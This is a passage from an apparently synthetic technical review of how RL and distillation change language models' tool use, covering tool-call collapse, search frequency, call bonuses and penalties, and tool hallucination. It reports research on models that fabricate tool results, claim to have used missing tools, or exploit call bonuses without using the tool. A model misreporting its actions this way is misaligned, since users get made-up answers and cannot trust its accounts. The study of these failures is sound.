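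Cheng and colleagues then looked for problems on which the teacher did much better with the interpreter than without it. Examples from these problems raised the student's HMMT score with tools to 75.0%, compared with 69.6% for examples from randomly chosen problems. The difference on BeyondAIME was only about a point. Choosing problems this way makes sense because the student sees code mainly where code helps.

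Fine-tuning on tool examples alone lowered the 4B model's score on BeyondAIME without the interpreter from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers ran out of tokens. The model still wrote programs, made up their output and continued its reasoning from them. When Cheng and colleagues mixed text-only solutions into the examples, the score recovered to 49.0%, but 19% of answers still ran out of tokens.

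In this case, training in tool use damaged reasoning without tools, the reverse of the erosion that this reference mainly covers. The training used SFT, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues found more prone to forgetting. Zhang and colleagues saw a related dependence on tools after RL. They trained one copy of their model with a limit of 50 tool calls per attempt and another with a limit of 10. When they allowed only two calls at test time, the 50-call copy scored 32.3% and the 10-call copy scored 51.5%. With up to 256 calls, the 50-call copy scored higher, by 83.0% to 77.7%.

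Cheng and colleagues also had to decide when to stop the fine-tuning. Early on, their 30B model's calls increased sharply while its accuracy fell, because it had learned the form of tool use before learning how to use the tool effectively. They began RL once further fine-tuning had restored accuracy. They gave no bonus for calls and used olympiad-level problems that are hard to solve in words, and the model kept using the interpreter. Yu and colleagues had offered a bonus and saw calls disappear, so the examples a model sees before RL and the difficulty of the problems appear to matter more than a small bonus per call.

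Ma and colleagues' method for separating a tool's contribution from a model's own improvement can also be applied to these figures. The 4B model's accuracy with the interpreter rose by 21 points on BeyondAIME. Its accuracy without the interpreter rose by 4.2 points, and the tool's contribution rose by the other 16.8, from minus 4.0 to plus 12.8. It was reasonable for the original model to ignore the interpreter, since it couldn't use it well, but the missing calls were a real weakness given what the same model could learn to do. Cheng and colleagues found that the 30B model used code more often to try small cases and search for patterns than to do exact arithmetic, so a model that uses the interpreter only for arithmetic will miss most of these uses.

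Other reasoning models often run code. *From Proof to Program* (2025) tested models on PYMATH, a set of problems chosen to encourage the use of code. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of them and GPT-5 on 73.7%, and on average the thinking models used it on 49.7% more problems than the non-thinking ones. These are different models, and their developers may have given them very different amounts of practice with tools. Even so, the results show that models can produce a long chain of thought and still run code.

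The concern in that study is the opposite fault. Some models, including GPT-5, used a program's output in place of a mathematical derivation without saying so. If a problem asks for a proof, a table of computed cases is not enough, and the model would have done better without running the program.

### How often reasoning models search

Search engines are a different case because reasoning cannproduce a fact that the model never learned. Yu and colleagues write that long-reasoning models call a search engine when a question goes beyond what they can work out internally. The team ran no search experiments themselves but cite three other projects, Search-R1, R1-Searcher and Search-o1.

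Those projects give the claim little support. The original Search-R1 and R1-Searcher experiments started from ordinary Qwen2.5 and Llama models. They show that RL can teach such models to search, but provide no evidence about models that have already learned to reason at length. *Search-o1* (2025) did use a long-reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, but relied on detailed instructions in the user's message. A model that searches when given such instructions may not search when the tool is merely available.

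Searching helps models answer factual questions. In *CAS*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on seven sets of such questions. A 3B model averaged 22% after RL without search and 34% after RL with it.

Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted searches directly in *Pangu DeepDiver*. They gave several models the same search procedure and 275 difficult questions from their WebPuzzle set. A model could send up to five queries in each round of searching.

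| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Search rounds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.4 | 17.0 | 2.24 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 27.1 | 1.39 |
| Pangu-7B-Reasoner | 15.0 | 20.4 | 3.80 |
| QwQ-32B | 21.9 | 31.4 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 1.48 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, searched less than the small Qwen chat model. QwQ-32B averaged less than one round of searching per question, so it must have answered some questions without searching. But GPT-4o, a chat model, searched slightly less than R1, and Pangu-7B-Reasoner, a reasoning model from Huawei, searched the most. R1 could also answer over four times as many questions from memory as the Qwen model. Differences in what the models already know may explain these counts just as well as reasoning training does.

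No one appears to have published how often DeepSeek's own distilled models search compared with the models they came from. Shi and colleagues come closest to directly measuring retrieval before and after distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's responses, which included searches. The model's search rounds fell from 2.24 to 1.75 on WebPuzzle and by between 33% and 43% on three other sets of questions. Its accuracy rose on all four, from 17.0% to 29.8% on WebPuzzle. DeepSeek's distilled models differ because their known training data contained no searches to copy.

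Whether distillation makes a student search more or less seems to depend on the teacher. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on successful searches by Qwen3-32B. The student's searches per question rose from 1.72 to 1.89, compared with the teacher's 3.02. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the teacher searched less than the student, and the student's searches fell. Pangu-7B-Reasoner's searches fell even further after the same training, from 3.80 rounds to 1.77. Distillation can teach a student to search rarely or often, whether or not that suits what the student knows.

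Thinking while answering has an effect of its own. *RAVine* (2025) had Qwen3 models research a question and write a report, with thinking on and off:

| Model | Turns, thinking | Turns, non-thinking | Completeness, thinking | Completeness, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 113.3 | 41.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 16.7 | 36.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 | 14.8 | 45.2 | 35.0 |

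With thinking on, every model took fewer turns and wrote a more complete report. The 8B model's 113 turns without thinking look more like repetition than careful research. The result for the 32B model is less clear, because its citations had lower recall and precision with thinking on. It took fewer than three turns in that mode, so it may have relied partly on memory, which can make a report more complete but doesn't supply sources.

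### When a missing search is a mistake

For a very small model, skipping a search is usually a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that small Qwen3 models searched less than large ones even though they had less knowledge. The researchers read the answers and found that the small models either made things up or struggled with the syntax of the search call, so some of the missing searches were failed attempts rather than decisions not to search.

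To test how far the models could rely on their own knowledge, they also ranked search queries by how confident the model was of knowing the answer, and had it answer the top 10% from memory. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, this lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 0.6 points and a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B's by 15 points, so even the smaller model's most confident answers weren't reliable enough to replace a search.

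To fix this, they kept only the training examples in which the teacher looked up everything it needed, and dropped those where it wrote something like "I remember". The 1.7B model's searches rose to 2.47 per question, and its HotpotQA score rose to 57.6, compared with 47.9 after ordinary distillation. The student had copied the teacher's habit of sometimes answering from memory but lacked the knowledge that made it work for the teacher.

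For larger models, researchers complain at least as often about too many searches. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, conclude that reasoning models are especially prone to this. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Their main measure is the cost per correct response:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25x + 500s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

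Here $g$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x$ the number it reads and $s$ the number of searches it runs. Declining to answer counts as correct when the question has no answer.

The problem is that $g$ includes the chain of thought. With no search engine at all, the reasoning model o4-mini already had a cost of 722, compared with 176 for the chat model GPT-4o-mini. Adding search raised o4-mini's cost by about 40% and made GPT-4o-mini's nearly five times as high. Xie and colleagues also counted searches on questions that the models got right, and these counts point the other way:

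| Average per question | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Searches made | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Searches needed | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Excess | 64% | 75% |

The number of searches needed is the fewest after which the model still answered correctly. By this count, the reasoning model searched half as often and wasted a smaller share of its searches. But the table leaves out wrong answers, where a missing search would matter most. It also compares two different models, so it can't show how reasoning training affected either of them.

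Not searching was sometimes the right decision on these questions. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search results can make an unanswerable question, such as who will win a future World Cup, look answerable.

Training a model to search can make unnecessary searching much worse. *SAAS* (2026) found that two models trained for search, StepSearch and HiPRAG, searched on 99.9% and 100% of the questions they could answer without it. Such a model will never show a fall in tool use, but it isn't deciding whether a search is needed. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that simply penalising every search made models skip searches even when they didn't know the answer. Its own method, which has the model first judge whether it knows enough, made 34–38%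 fewer unnecessary searches than Search-R1.

Shi and colleagues tried a more selective reward for their DeepDiver models. Successful attempts that used search earned an extra point only if every attempt at the same question without search failed. Unlike a reward that requires a call every time, this one encourages search only on questions where the model seems to need it. During RL, the 7B Qwen model's search rounds on WebPuzzle rose from 1.85 to 2.51, and its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 37.6%. They also made the grading stricter partway through, which helped a lot, so the extra point doesn't explain all of the improvement.

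## Why outcome rewards can drive tool calls out

In several experiments, the number of tool calls fell almost to zero during training with an outcome-only reward, even though a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the model called a tool. The best-controlled of these experiments used agents that answer questions about images.

### One reward, three starting points

Hu and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a chat model that can read images, and gave it two tools. Zoom crops and enlarges part of an image, and Code runs Python. They fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on its own set of 2,000 examples. All three sets shared 500 examples with no tool calls. The other 1,500 contained one call each in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and at least four in the High set. Examples were about equally long across the three sets.

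The researchers then trained all three copies with the same GRPO setup, using 32 updates, 512 questions per update and five attempts at each question. The reward depended only on the final answer. After training, the researchers tested each copy on 6,431 questions about charts, mathematics and detailed photographs, once with the tools and once without.

| Fine-tuning examples | Stage | Tool initiation rate | Accuracy, tools available | Accuracy, tools removed |
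|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (one call) | Before RL | 67.7% | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| | After RL | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Medium (two or three) | Before RL | 58.5% | 47.4% | 62.1% |
| | After RL | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| High (four or more) | Before RL | 50.6% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| | After RL | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

With tools available, the three models scored within 1.5 points of each other, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the difference in how they worked.

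The results from before RL explain much of the drop in tool calls. At that stage, the High model scored 20 points lower when it was offered tools. Fine-tuning had taught it to make calls but not to benefit from them. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge a sample of the model's work on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures. By that judgment, the model correctly used only 7.7% of the results that Code returned. RL removed most of the 20-point loss, and the model stopped making most of its calls.

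After RL, the High model could still make tool calls, but it had mostly stopped using tools at all. In the few answers where it did use one, it averaged 6.3 calls, up from 5.6 before RL.

### An equation for the initiation rate

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of training. Take a single question and list every attempt the model might make. Attempt $\tau$ has probability $p(\tau)$ and earns a reward $R(\tau)$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $A$ be the model's overall accuracy on the question. The simplification is that training changes each probability at the rate

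$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt} = (R(\tau) - A)\,p(\tau)$$

A correct attempt grows at the rate $1 - A$ and a wrong one shrinks at the rate $A$. This resembles GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average, but Hu and colleagues note that it isn't an exact restatement of it.

Now split the attempts by whether they contain a tool call. Let $I$ be the total probability of those that do, $C$ the accuracy among them, and $D$ the accuracy among the rest. The attempts with a call consist of correct ones, with probability $IC$, and wrong ones, with probability $I(1-C)$. Adding up their growth and shrinkage gives

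$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (1-A)\,IC - A\,I(1-C) = I(C - A)$$

Overall accuracy is a weighted average, $A = IC + (1-I)D$. Substituting it turns $C - A$ into $(1-I)(C-D)$, so

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool calls become more common if the model does better with them than without them, and rarer if it does worse. The comparison is between the model's own attempts at that point in training, so the model will call even a tool that would help a skilled user less often if it currently uses that tool badly.

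The factor $I(1-I)$ is zero when the model never calls a tool, because training then has no calls to strengthen. This fits what happened to the thinking model that Yu and colleagues trained, which rarely called its interpreter at the start of training and then stopped calling it completely, despite a bonus for each call.

The equation applies to one question at a time, so figures pooled across questions can mislead. A model that saves its calls for hard questions can have lower accuracy with calls than without, even if every call helps. The last two columns of the table also pool questions. They compare the same questions with the tools present and absent, including those on which the model made no call, so the difference between the columns is not $C - D$.

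### How far the equation lets calls fall

Hu and colleagues solve their equations for accuracy but not for $I$. The solution for $I$ below and the conclusions drawn from it are not in their paper.

Under their rule, each attempt's probability grows in proportion to $e^{R(\tau)t}$. A correct attempt's weight is multiplied by $e^t$, a wrong one's stays the same, and dividing by the total keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Writing a subscript 0 for values at the start of RL,

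$$I(t) = I_0\,\frac{C_0 e^t + 1 - C_0}{A_0 e^t + 1 - A_0} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{I_0 C_0}{A_0}$$

Training eventually leaves only correct attempts, so the initiation rate approaches the share of correct attempts that used a tool when training began.

Suppose $I_0 = 0.5$, $C_0 = 0.4$ and $D_0 = 0.6$. Out of 100 attempts, 50 use the tool and 20 of those are right, while 30 of the 50 without a call are right. The tool was therefore used in 20 of the 50 correct attempts, or 40%. As training raises overall accuracy from 50% to 80%, the initiation rate falls from 50% to 44%. It never falls below 40%, because $C$ and $D$ both climb towards 1, and once every attempt is right, attempts with and without a call earn the same reward.

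So the idealised model explains why calls fell but not why they almost vanished. The High model's figures also show this, if one treats the whole test as a single question. The rule shrinks all wrong attempts by the same factor, and wrong answers fell from 56.5% to 33.8% of the total during RL, a factor of 0.60. Even if every attempt with a call had been wrong at the start, the rule would have reduced the initiation rate only to about 30%, but the actual rate fell to 5.4%. Pooling the questions makes this check rough, because failed calls would shrink faster if they were concentrated on questions that the model usually answered correctly without a tool.

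The most important thing the equation leaves out is probably that **all questions share the same weights**. In the equation, training stays on one question until the model always gets it right. In the experiment, 32 updates of 512 questions were just enough to use each of the 16,384 training questions once. Every update brought new questions, on which the High model presumably still did worse with a call than without one. The gap between $C$ and $D$ therefore had no chance to close in the way the equation assumes, and a general tendency to answer directly could carry over from one question to the next. If $C$ and $D$ stay at 0.4 and 0.6, the same equation gives a very different result:

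$$\frac{I(t)}{1-I(t)} = \frac{I_0}{1-I_0}\,e^{-0.2t}$$

The rate now falls to zero. Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but under it the same modest disadvantage leads to a near-total collapse.

Shared weights also make the collapse more harmful. In the equation, the initiation rate doesn't change on a question that the model always gets wrong, because every reward equals the average. But a real model uses the same weights for every question, so if it learns to answer easy questions directly, it may start answering hard ones directly too. This could be how a model ends up like the one that Ma and colleagues studied, which often failed to zoom in when it should have.

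Finite sampling matters more once calls are rare. In the equation, every possible attempt influences training, however unlikely, but an actual run uses only the attempts it samples. With an initiation rate of 5.4% and five attempts per question, about three quarters of the groups contain no call. A useful call could go unrewarded for a long time because the model never tried it. This wouldn't start a decline, but it would slow any recovery. When Hu and colleagues doubled the High run to 64 updates, the initiation rate fell to 0.12%.

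Length limits can lower $C$ for reasons unrelated to the tool's value. Each attempt could contain at most eight calls and 8,192 tokens, and the High model averaged 5.6 calls when it used a tool. An attempt that reaches a limit before giving an answer receives no reward, even if its calls were finding the right information.

### Visual agents that stop zooming

The High model had only just learned to use its tools, and had not learned to use them well. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found a similar collapse in Mini-o3, an agent that other researchers had already trained to zoom using both SFT and RL. They gave Mini-o3 more RL on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of a scene, such as which of two objects a man is facing. The share of attempts in which it zoomed fell from about 20% to 2% within 80 steps, while its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose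 to 59.2%. Training on a larger set of 6,000 questions produced the same decline from a starting rate of about 40%.

Another copy of the agent, which couldn't zoom during training or testing, scored 58.1%. Kim and colleagues take the 1.1-point difference as evidence that early zooming works as scaffolding, helping the model learn to answer without the tool. The difference alone is too small to support that conclusion. It comes from 5,250 questions, and they don't report repeating the comparison with other random seeds.

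Their next experiment is more persuasive. They added a term to the training objective that keeps the model's next-token probabilities spread out, so that its attempts stay varied. With the term used throughout training, accuracy reached 62.9%, although zooming still fell to about 3%. With the same term but zooming banned, accuracy was only 57.8%. Using the term for only the first 60 steps, with zooming allowed, gave 62.5%. The model seems to have learned something from varied early zooming that it kept after it had nearly stopped zooming. On these questions, the model improved while its initiation rate fell.

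Kim and colleagues also examined whether GRPO's treatment of long attempts caused the collapse. Attempts with a zoom are longer because the model writes the call, receives a new image and then writes more reasoning. GRPO normally averages the loss over the tokens of each attempt, so each token in a long correct attempt gets less credit than a token in a short one. Kim and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights all tokens equally. They also excluded attempts that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as failures. Zooming still collapsed, so GRPO's length bias can't be the whole explanation. But they didn't run the ordinary GRPO loss for comparison, so the bias might still make a collapse faster. They say the result doesn't establish a cause.

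Perhaps the tool wasn't needed very often. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) supports this for other visual agents. It examined two trained agents on four families of tasks and found little evidence that tools consistently let them solve more problems. Many calls came on questions that the agents already solved without tools. In the equation, such questions have $C$ close to $D$, so the reward gives little incentive to call the tool, and even a small disadvantage to calling it could lead the agent to stop.

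In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about long videos. The agent receives frames spread over the whole video and can call a tool to look more closely at a section. Within seven training steps, its tool calls dropped to nearly zero, while accuracy swung between 45% and 74%. Yang and colleagues blame the overview frames, which were often enough to answer the question.

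Their remedy is to vary the number of overview frames at random, so that on some prompts the model sees too little to answer without the tool. In the equation, this lowers $D$ and leaves the reward for a correct answer unchanged. Together with a fix for badly formatted output, it kept the tool in use during training. The finished system scored 7.9% higher than the original model on average across six benchmarks. The remedy can't help a model that makes no calls to begin with. When Yang and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on an older Qwen model with a weaker tendency to call tools, its output stayed well formatted but contained no calls for the reward to act on.

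### When the same reward brings calls up

If a tool helps and the model can use it, an outcome-only reward should increase tool calls. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. An increase was plausible because the model often made arithmetic mistakes in its reasoning, which a calculator prevents.

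Researchers fine-tuned a model on examples with calculator calls, many placed where the original reasoning had gone wrong. They then ran RL with a reward for the final answer. Calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy on 1,024 new problems rose from 35.8% to 60.7%. After the same number of training steps, the model with a calculator scored 56.6% and a model without one scored 50.6%.

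Not all of those calls were useful. In one example, the model had to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. It found $(99-11)/(48-46) = 44$, wrote that this works, and only then ran the calculator. Some of the fine-tuning examples end with this kind of confirming call, and RL could preserve the habit as long as the extra call doesn't make the answer wrong.

Xu and Wang got these results with RLOO, an algorithm related to GRPO. Their GRPO run broke down after about 30 steps, with reward and tool use falling together, which looks like unstable training. In the visual agents, however, accuracy rose as tool calls disappeared.

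In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) also saw tool calls increase under a reward for answers, but only after a separate stage of tool training. That first stage rewarded the model for using its tools correctly, for example by turning a rotated page upright or zooming in on the right object. The second stage rewarded only the answer and its format, and the model typically called tools more often as the stage went on.

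On rotated and flipped documents, this two-stage training scored 77.3, compared with 62.6 for training that rewarded answers from the start. Training with both rewards at once scored only 58.1, and the model often reasoned in words instead of using tools. The first stage raises $C$ in the equation before the outcome reward introduces the comparison with $D$. Rotated pages also help, because the model struggles to read them without turning them upright.

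### Bonuses for calling a tool

An obvious way to stop tool use from collapsing is to reward tool calls. Kim and colleagues gave extra reward to correct answers that used the zoom tool, and the initiation rate rose from 20% to 100%. Accuracy was 59.9%, only 0.7 points above the run without the bonus. That difference means little, because the automatic judge disagreed with human checkers on 2.3% of answers from the run without the bonus and 6.25% from the run with it.

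The model zoomed about three times as often but kept looking at the same places. On a different test of depth perception, accuracy fell from the original agent's 77.6% to 74.5% with the bonus and to 76.7% with ordinary RL. Kim and colleagues also tried a bonus that applied only when the model was using the tool too rarely on a question, but it drove tool use to nearly 100% within 20 steps.

The idealised model can be extended to suggest why a bonus for tool calls so easily overshoots, though this extension, like the solution for $I$, isn't in Hu and colleagues' paper. Suppose a correct answer with a call earns $1 + \lambda$ and a correct answer without one earns 1. The weights of these attempts grow as $e^{(1+\lambda)t}$ and $e^t$, so if the language model succeeds with the tool even occasionally, the attempts with a call eventually take over completely for any positive $\lambda$, however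 small.

GRPO can make a small bonus for tool use take effect quickly. Suppose all five attempts at a question are correct, and the two that used a tool earn a bonus of 0.01. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, those two attempts get an advantage of 1.22, the same as if they had been the only correct ones. On a question the model has mastered, a bonus of 0.01 can therefore count for as much as correctness does on questions it sometimes gets wrong.

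A bonus for tool calls can also reward calls that don't affect the answer. Dong and colleagues found that their model often answered first and then used the tool, which still earned it the bonus. The bonus raised the score on rotated documents from 62.6 to 71.1, but accuracy on one set of high-resolution photographs fell from 92.2% to 84.3%.

### Penalties for calling a tool

Some developers want fewer tool calls because each one takes time and costs money. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at long research tasks and judged that 68% of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence.

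The argument about bonuses applies in reverse to penalties. If a correct answer with a tool call earns slightly less than one without, idealised training drives calls to zero on every question that the model sometimes answers correctly without a tool. Calls remain only on questions that it can never answer correctly without one, and even those calls are at risk because training on other questions changes the same weights. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies a tiny penalty just as it does a tiny bonus.

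The timing of the penalty may matter too. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training may stop a model from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them before it learns when they help. The concern is reasonable, but they raise it as a criticism of earlier work and don't test it by starting the same penalty at different times.

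What Chen and colleagues did test is a penalty that depends on how well the model is doing. They multiply the reward for each attempt by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c - c_{\min})}$$

Here $d$ is the share of attempts at the question that failed, $c$ is the number of calls in this attempt, $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a correct attempt that makes two more calls than $c_{\min}$ keeps 24% of its reward if 14 of 16 attempts at the question are right, and 89% if only 2 are. Early in training the model fails often, so the penalty is weak. Accuracy over roughly the first 25 steps was similar whatever the value of $\beta$. Later on, a moderate penalty improved accuracy and a very large one reduced it.

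Chen and colleagues also make at least two of the 16 attempts at each question without tools, so training always has some unaided answers for comparison. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their full method raised a 7B Qwen model's average score by about 7% in relative terms and cut its tool calls by 18%. They were trying to fix overuse, the opposite of a collapse, because their models had come to use tools even for trivial sums. The equation allows for both overuse and collapse. On four sets of factual questions, the 7B model averaged 12.2 when it answered from memory and 46.8 after GRPO with search, so attempts that searched would usually have had the advantage.

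Ye and colleagues saw tool use collapse when the reward favoured fewer calls. At the largest of the three model sizes they trained, 27 billion parameters, a comparison run with a conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no calls partway through training. Pressure to save calls can therefore remain dangerous after the early steps. Ye and colleagues also criticise earlier methods for using a standard that changes as the model does. One of these, OTC-PO, judges each attempt against the fewest calls in any correct attempt from the same group. If that minimum falls from three calls to two during training, the target becomes stricter.

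Their own method sets a budget of tool calls for each task before training begins. It also lists the evidence that a good attempt should find, and penalizes attempts for anything missing. An attempt that makes no calls finds no evidence from tools, so it receives a penalty equal to a full budget, even if its answer is right. They also add a known successful attempt with tool calls to every group of attempts being compared, so no group consists only of attempts without calls. Their 27B, 9B and 4B models all kept calling tools throughout training. On GAIA, a test of long tasks with several tools, each model ran in a low-effort and a high-effort mode. In five of these six cases, the trained model succeeded more often than its starting model and made fewer calls.

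### Call-heavy examples in PRIOR and ASTER

Examples with many tool calls led to a collapse in PRIOR, an experiment by Hu and colleagues, but kept the tool in use in ASTER, an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a code interpreter.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model reasons before each call. Their three sets of examples were about equally long, so more calls left less room for reasoning before each one. Examples averaged 623 tokens of reasoning per call in the Low set, 302 in the Medium set and 161 in the High set. In their view, ASTER varied the number of calls and the budget for them, while they kept total length fixed and varied the amount of reasoning before each call.

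One of their examples shows why this reasoning could matter. The task is to use a chart of mobile revenue to calculate a percentage of the 2024 total. The model trained on the High set mistook the 4G revenue, 540, for the total, so Code divided by the wrong number. A model trained on examples with more reasoning first added the revenue from all four network generations to get 815, and its code gave the right answer.

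To test the idea, they kept only the High examples with the most reasoning per call, 320 out of 2,000, and repeated them so that the total amount of training text stayed about the same. They compared this set with several others after identical RL:

| Examples taken from the High set | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.2% |
| Most reasoning per call | 69.8% |
| Most reasoning in total | 65.2% |
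| Random | 66.7% |
| Random, but matched for source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.4% |

Over three training seeds, the filtered set averaged 69.6% and the full set 67.5%, so the improvement looks real. It is less clear how much of it comes from the reasoning. The matched random set scored 1.4 points below the filtered set, which is less than half the ordinary random set's shortfall. Even that 1.4-point gap is uncertain, because scores from the full High set varied by about a point between seeds and Hu and colleagues report only one score for the matched set.

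They also cut about half of the reasoning from a set of examples and left the tool calls unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. The missing reasoning may have been useful, but deleting sentences from the middle of an explanation also leaves text that doesn't follow, and the model may have learned from that too.

The initiation rate gives the explanation less support. In the longer training run, the rate for the model trained on the filtered examples fell from 58.5% to 5.2% in 32 updates, almost as far as the rate for the model trained on the full set. More reasoning before each call didn't prevent the collapse, but it may have made recovery possible. By update 64, the rate had risen to 19.1% for the model trained on the filtered examples and was nearly zero for the other.

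The equation can't produce such a recovery on a single question, because $C$ and $D$ keep their original order as they rise. Either the model became better at using its tools relative to answering directly, or helpful calls increased more slowly than harmful ones disappeared. The accuracy figures fit the first explanation. After 32 updates, having tools available raised the filtered model's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the High model's by 2.7.

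Other differences between PRIOR and ASTER seem at least as important as the reasoning before each call. Zhang and colleagues used competition mathematics, where the interpreter eventually helped a lot, while Hu and colleagues used questions that their model often answered better without tools. Zhang and colleagues also allowed far more calls per attempt, used only examples with no failed calls, and started from a model that already reasoned at length. A model that has seen many good calls, on problems where calls help, should have $C$ above $D$ on more questions.

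To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the problems, researchers could run RL twice from the same call-heavy examples, once on problems that need the tool and once on problems that don't. Repeating both runs with longer reasoning before each call would also test Hu and colleagues' explanation.

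## Calls to tools that do not exist

A model can also make too many calls, by calling a tool it doesn't have or reporting a result that no tool returned. Researchers call this tool hallucination, a term that usually also includes calling a real tool that can't do what the user asked. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reasoning Trap* that reasoning training makes tool hallucination worse. In their experiments, models hallucinated tools more often after learning to reason by RL or distillation, even when the training involved no tools. If they are right, reasoning training makes models less likely to hold back from calls they shouldn't make, and a test of call validity would miss this.

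### SimpleToolHalluBench

To measure this, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called SimpleToolHalluBench. They took 349 tools from an existing safety benchmark, covering areas such as web search, money transfers and healthcare, and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. Annotators removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, which left 296 tools. The model gets 296 requests with no tools in one half of the test, and 296 requests with one irrelevant tool each in the other. The correct response is always to say that the necessary tool is missing.

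In one request from the first half, the user asks the model to use `get_restaurant_address` to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no extra training, replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In a request from the second half, a user wants to send a vehicle along a different highway because of construction. The model called the only available tool, even though that tool updates the calibration of the vehicle's sensors.

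The no-tool requests refer to the missing tool as if it existed, and the system prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant, not that it has no tools. A model that answers as if it had the tool is therefore accepting the user's false premise rather than inventing a tool itself. This is still a serious fault, because the user gets a made-up address.

DeepSeek-R1 judges the responses. Under its instructions, any direct answer counts as a hallucination, even one that mentions no tool, so the rates mix false claims of tool use with ordinary made-up answers. Yin and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but don't give a figure.

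### Reinforcement learning on tool tasks

Yin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReCall, an existing method in which the model thinks, calls tools, reads the results and earns a reward for the outcome. The tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic dataset. Over about 1,200 training steps, the model's reward on SynTool rose, and so did both hallucination rates.

They then trained another copy on the same tasks, with the same reward and settings, but without a thinking block:

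| Model | Hallucination, no tool offered | Hallucination, irrelevant tool offered | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After RL with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training with thinking also made the model better at legitimate calls, even as it made calls to nonexistent tools more frequent. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn items rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Its IFEval score fell by only 2.6 points, so a general decline in following instructions can't explain the calls to nonexistent tools.

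The training tasks help explain why. Every SynTool task comes with the tools needed to solve it, so the model never earned a reward for saying that a tool was missing. The distractor prompt also tells a reasoning model to think and then make any calls it needs, which is the sequence that ReCall rewarded.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. But the two runs also differ in how much the model learned. With thinking, the reward rose by 0.23, and without it by only 0.06. Suppose hallucination simply rises in proportion to reward. The run without thinking added 6.6 points of hallucination when no tool was offered, so a run that learned as much as the thinking one would have added

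$$6.6 \times \frac{0.23}{0.06} \approx 25 \text{ points}$$

The actual increase with thinking was 55 points. By this rough estimate, extra learning accounts for a little under half of the increase, and thinking for the rest. But the estimate is very uncertain, because the 6.6-point rise has a 95% margin of error of 7.8 points. At the top of that range, learning alone would account for all 55 points.

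Yin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so they could compare the two runs more fairly by using the checkpoint where the thinking model's reward was also 0.28. If the model's hallucination rate was already far above 41% at that checkpoint, thinking would be the more likely cause.

Thinking during tool RL doesn't always have this effect. The same Qwen model was more restrained in calling tools after Qian and colleagues trained it with a chain of thought, perhaps because their examples allowed it to write an ordinary reply instead of a call.

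### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

In the experiment most relevant to tool-free RL, Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train the same Qwen model for about 400 steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Both hallucination rates rose steadily, though the final rates are shown only in a chart. In one test, a user asked to change the end date of a project called TL_001, and the trained model called `adjust_vehicle_route` with TL_001 as the route name.

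Practice at calling tools can't have caused this. Yin and colleagues suggest that RL reinforces a confident style of reasoning that fills gaps with plausible inventions. A simpler explanation is that every GSM8K problem has an answer, so a model is never rewarded for admitting that it can't answer.

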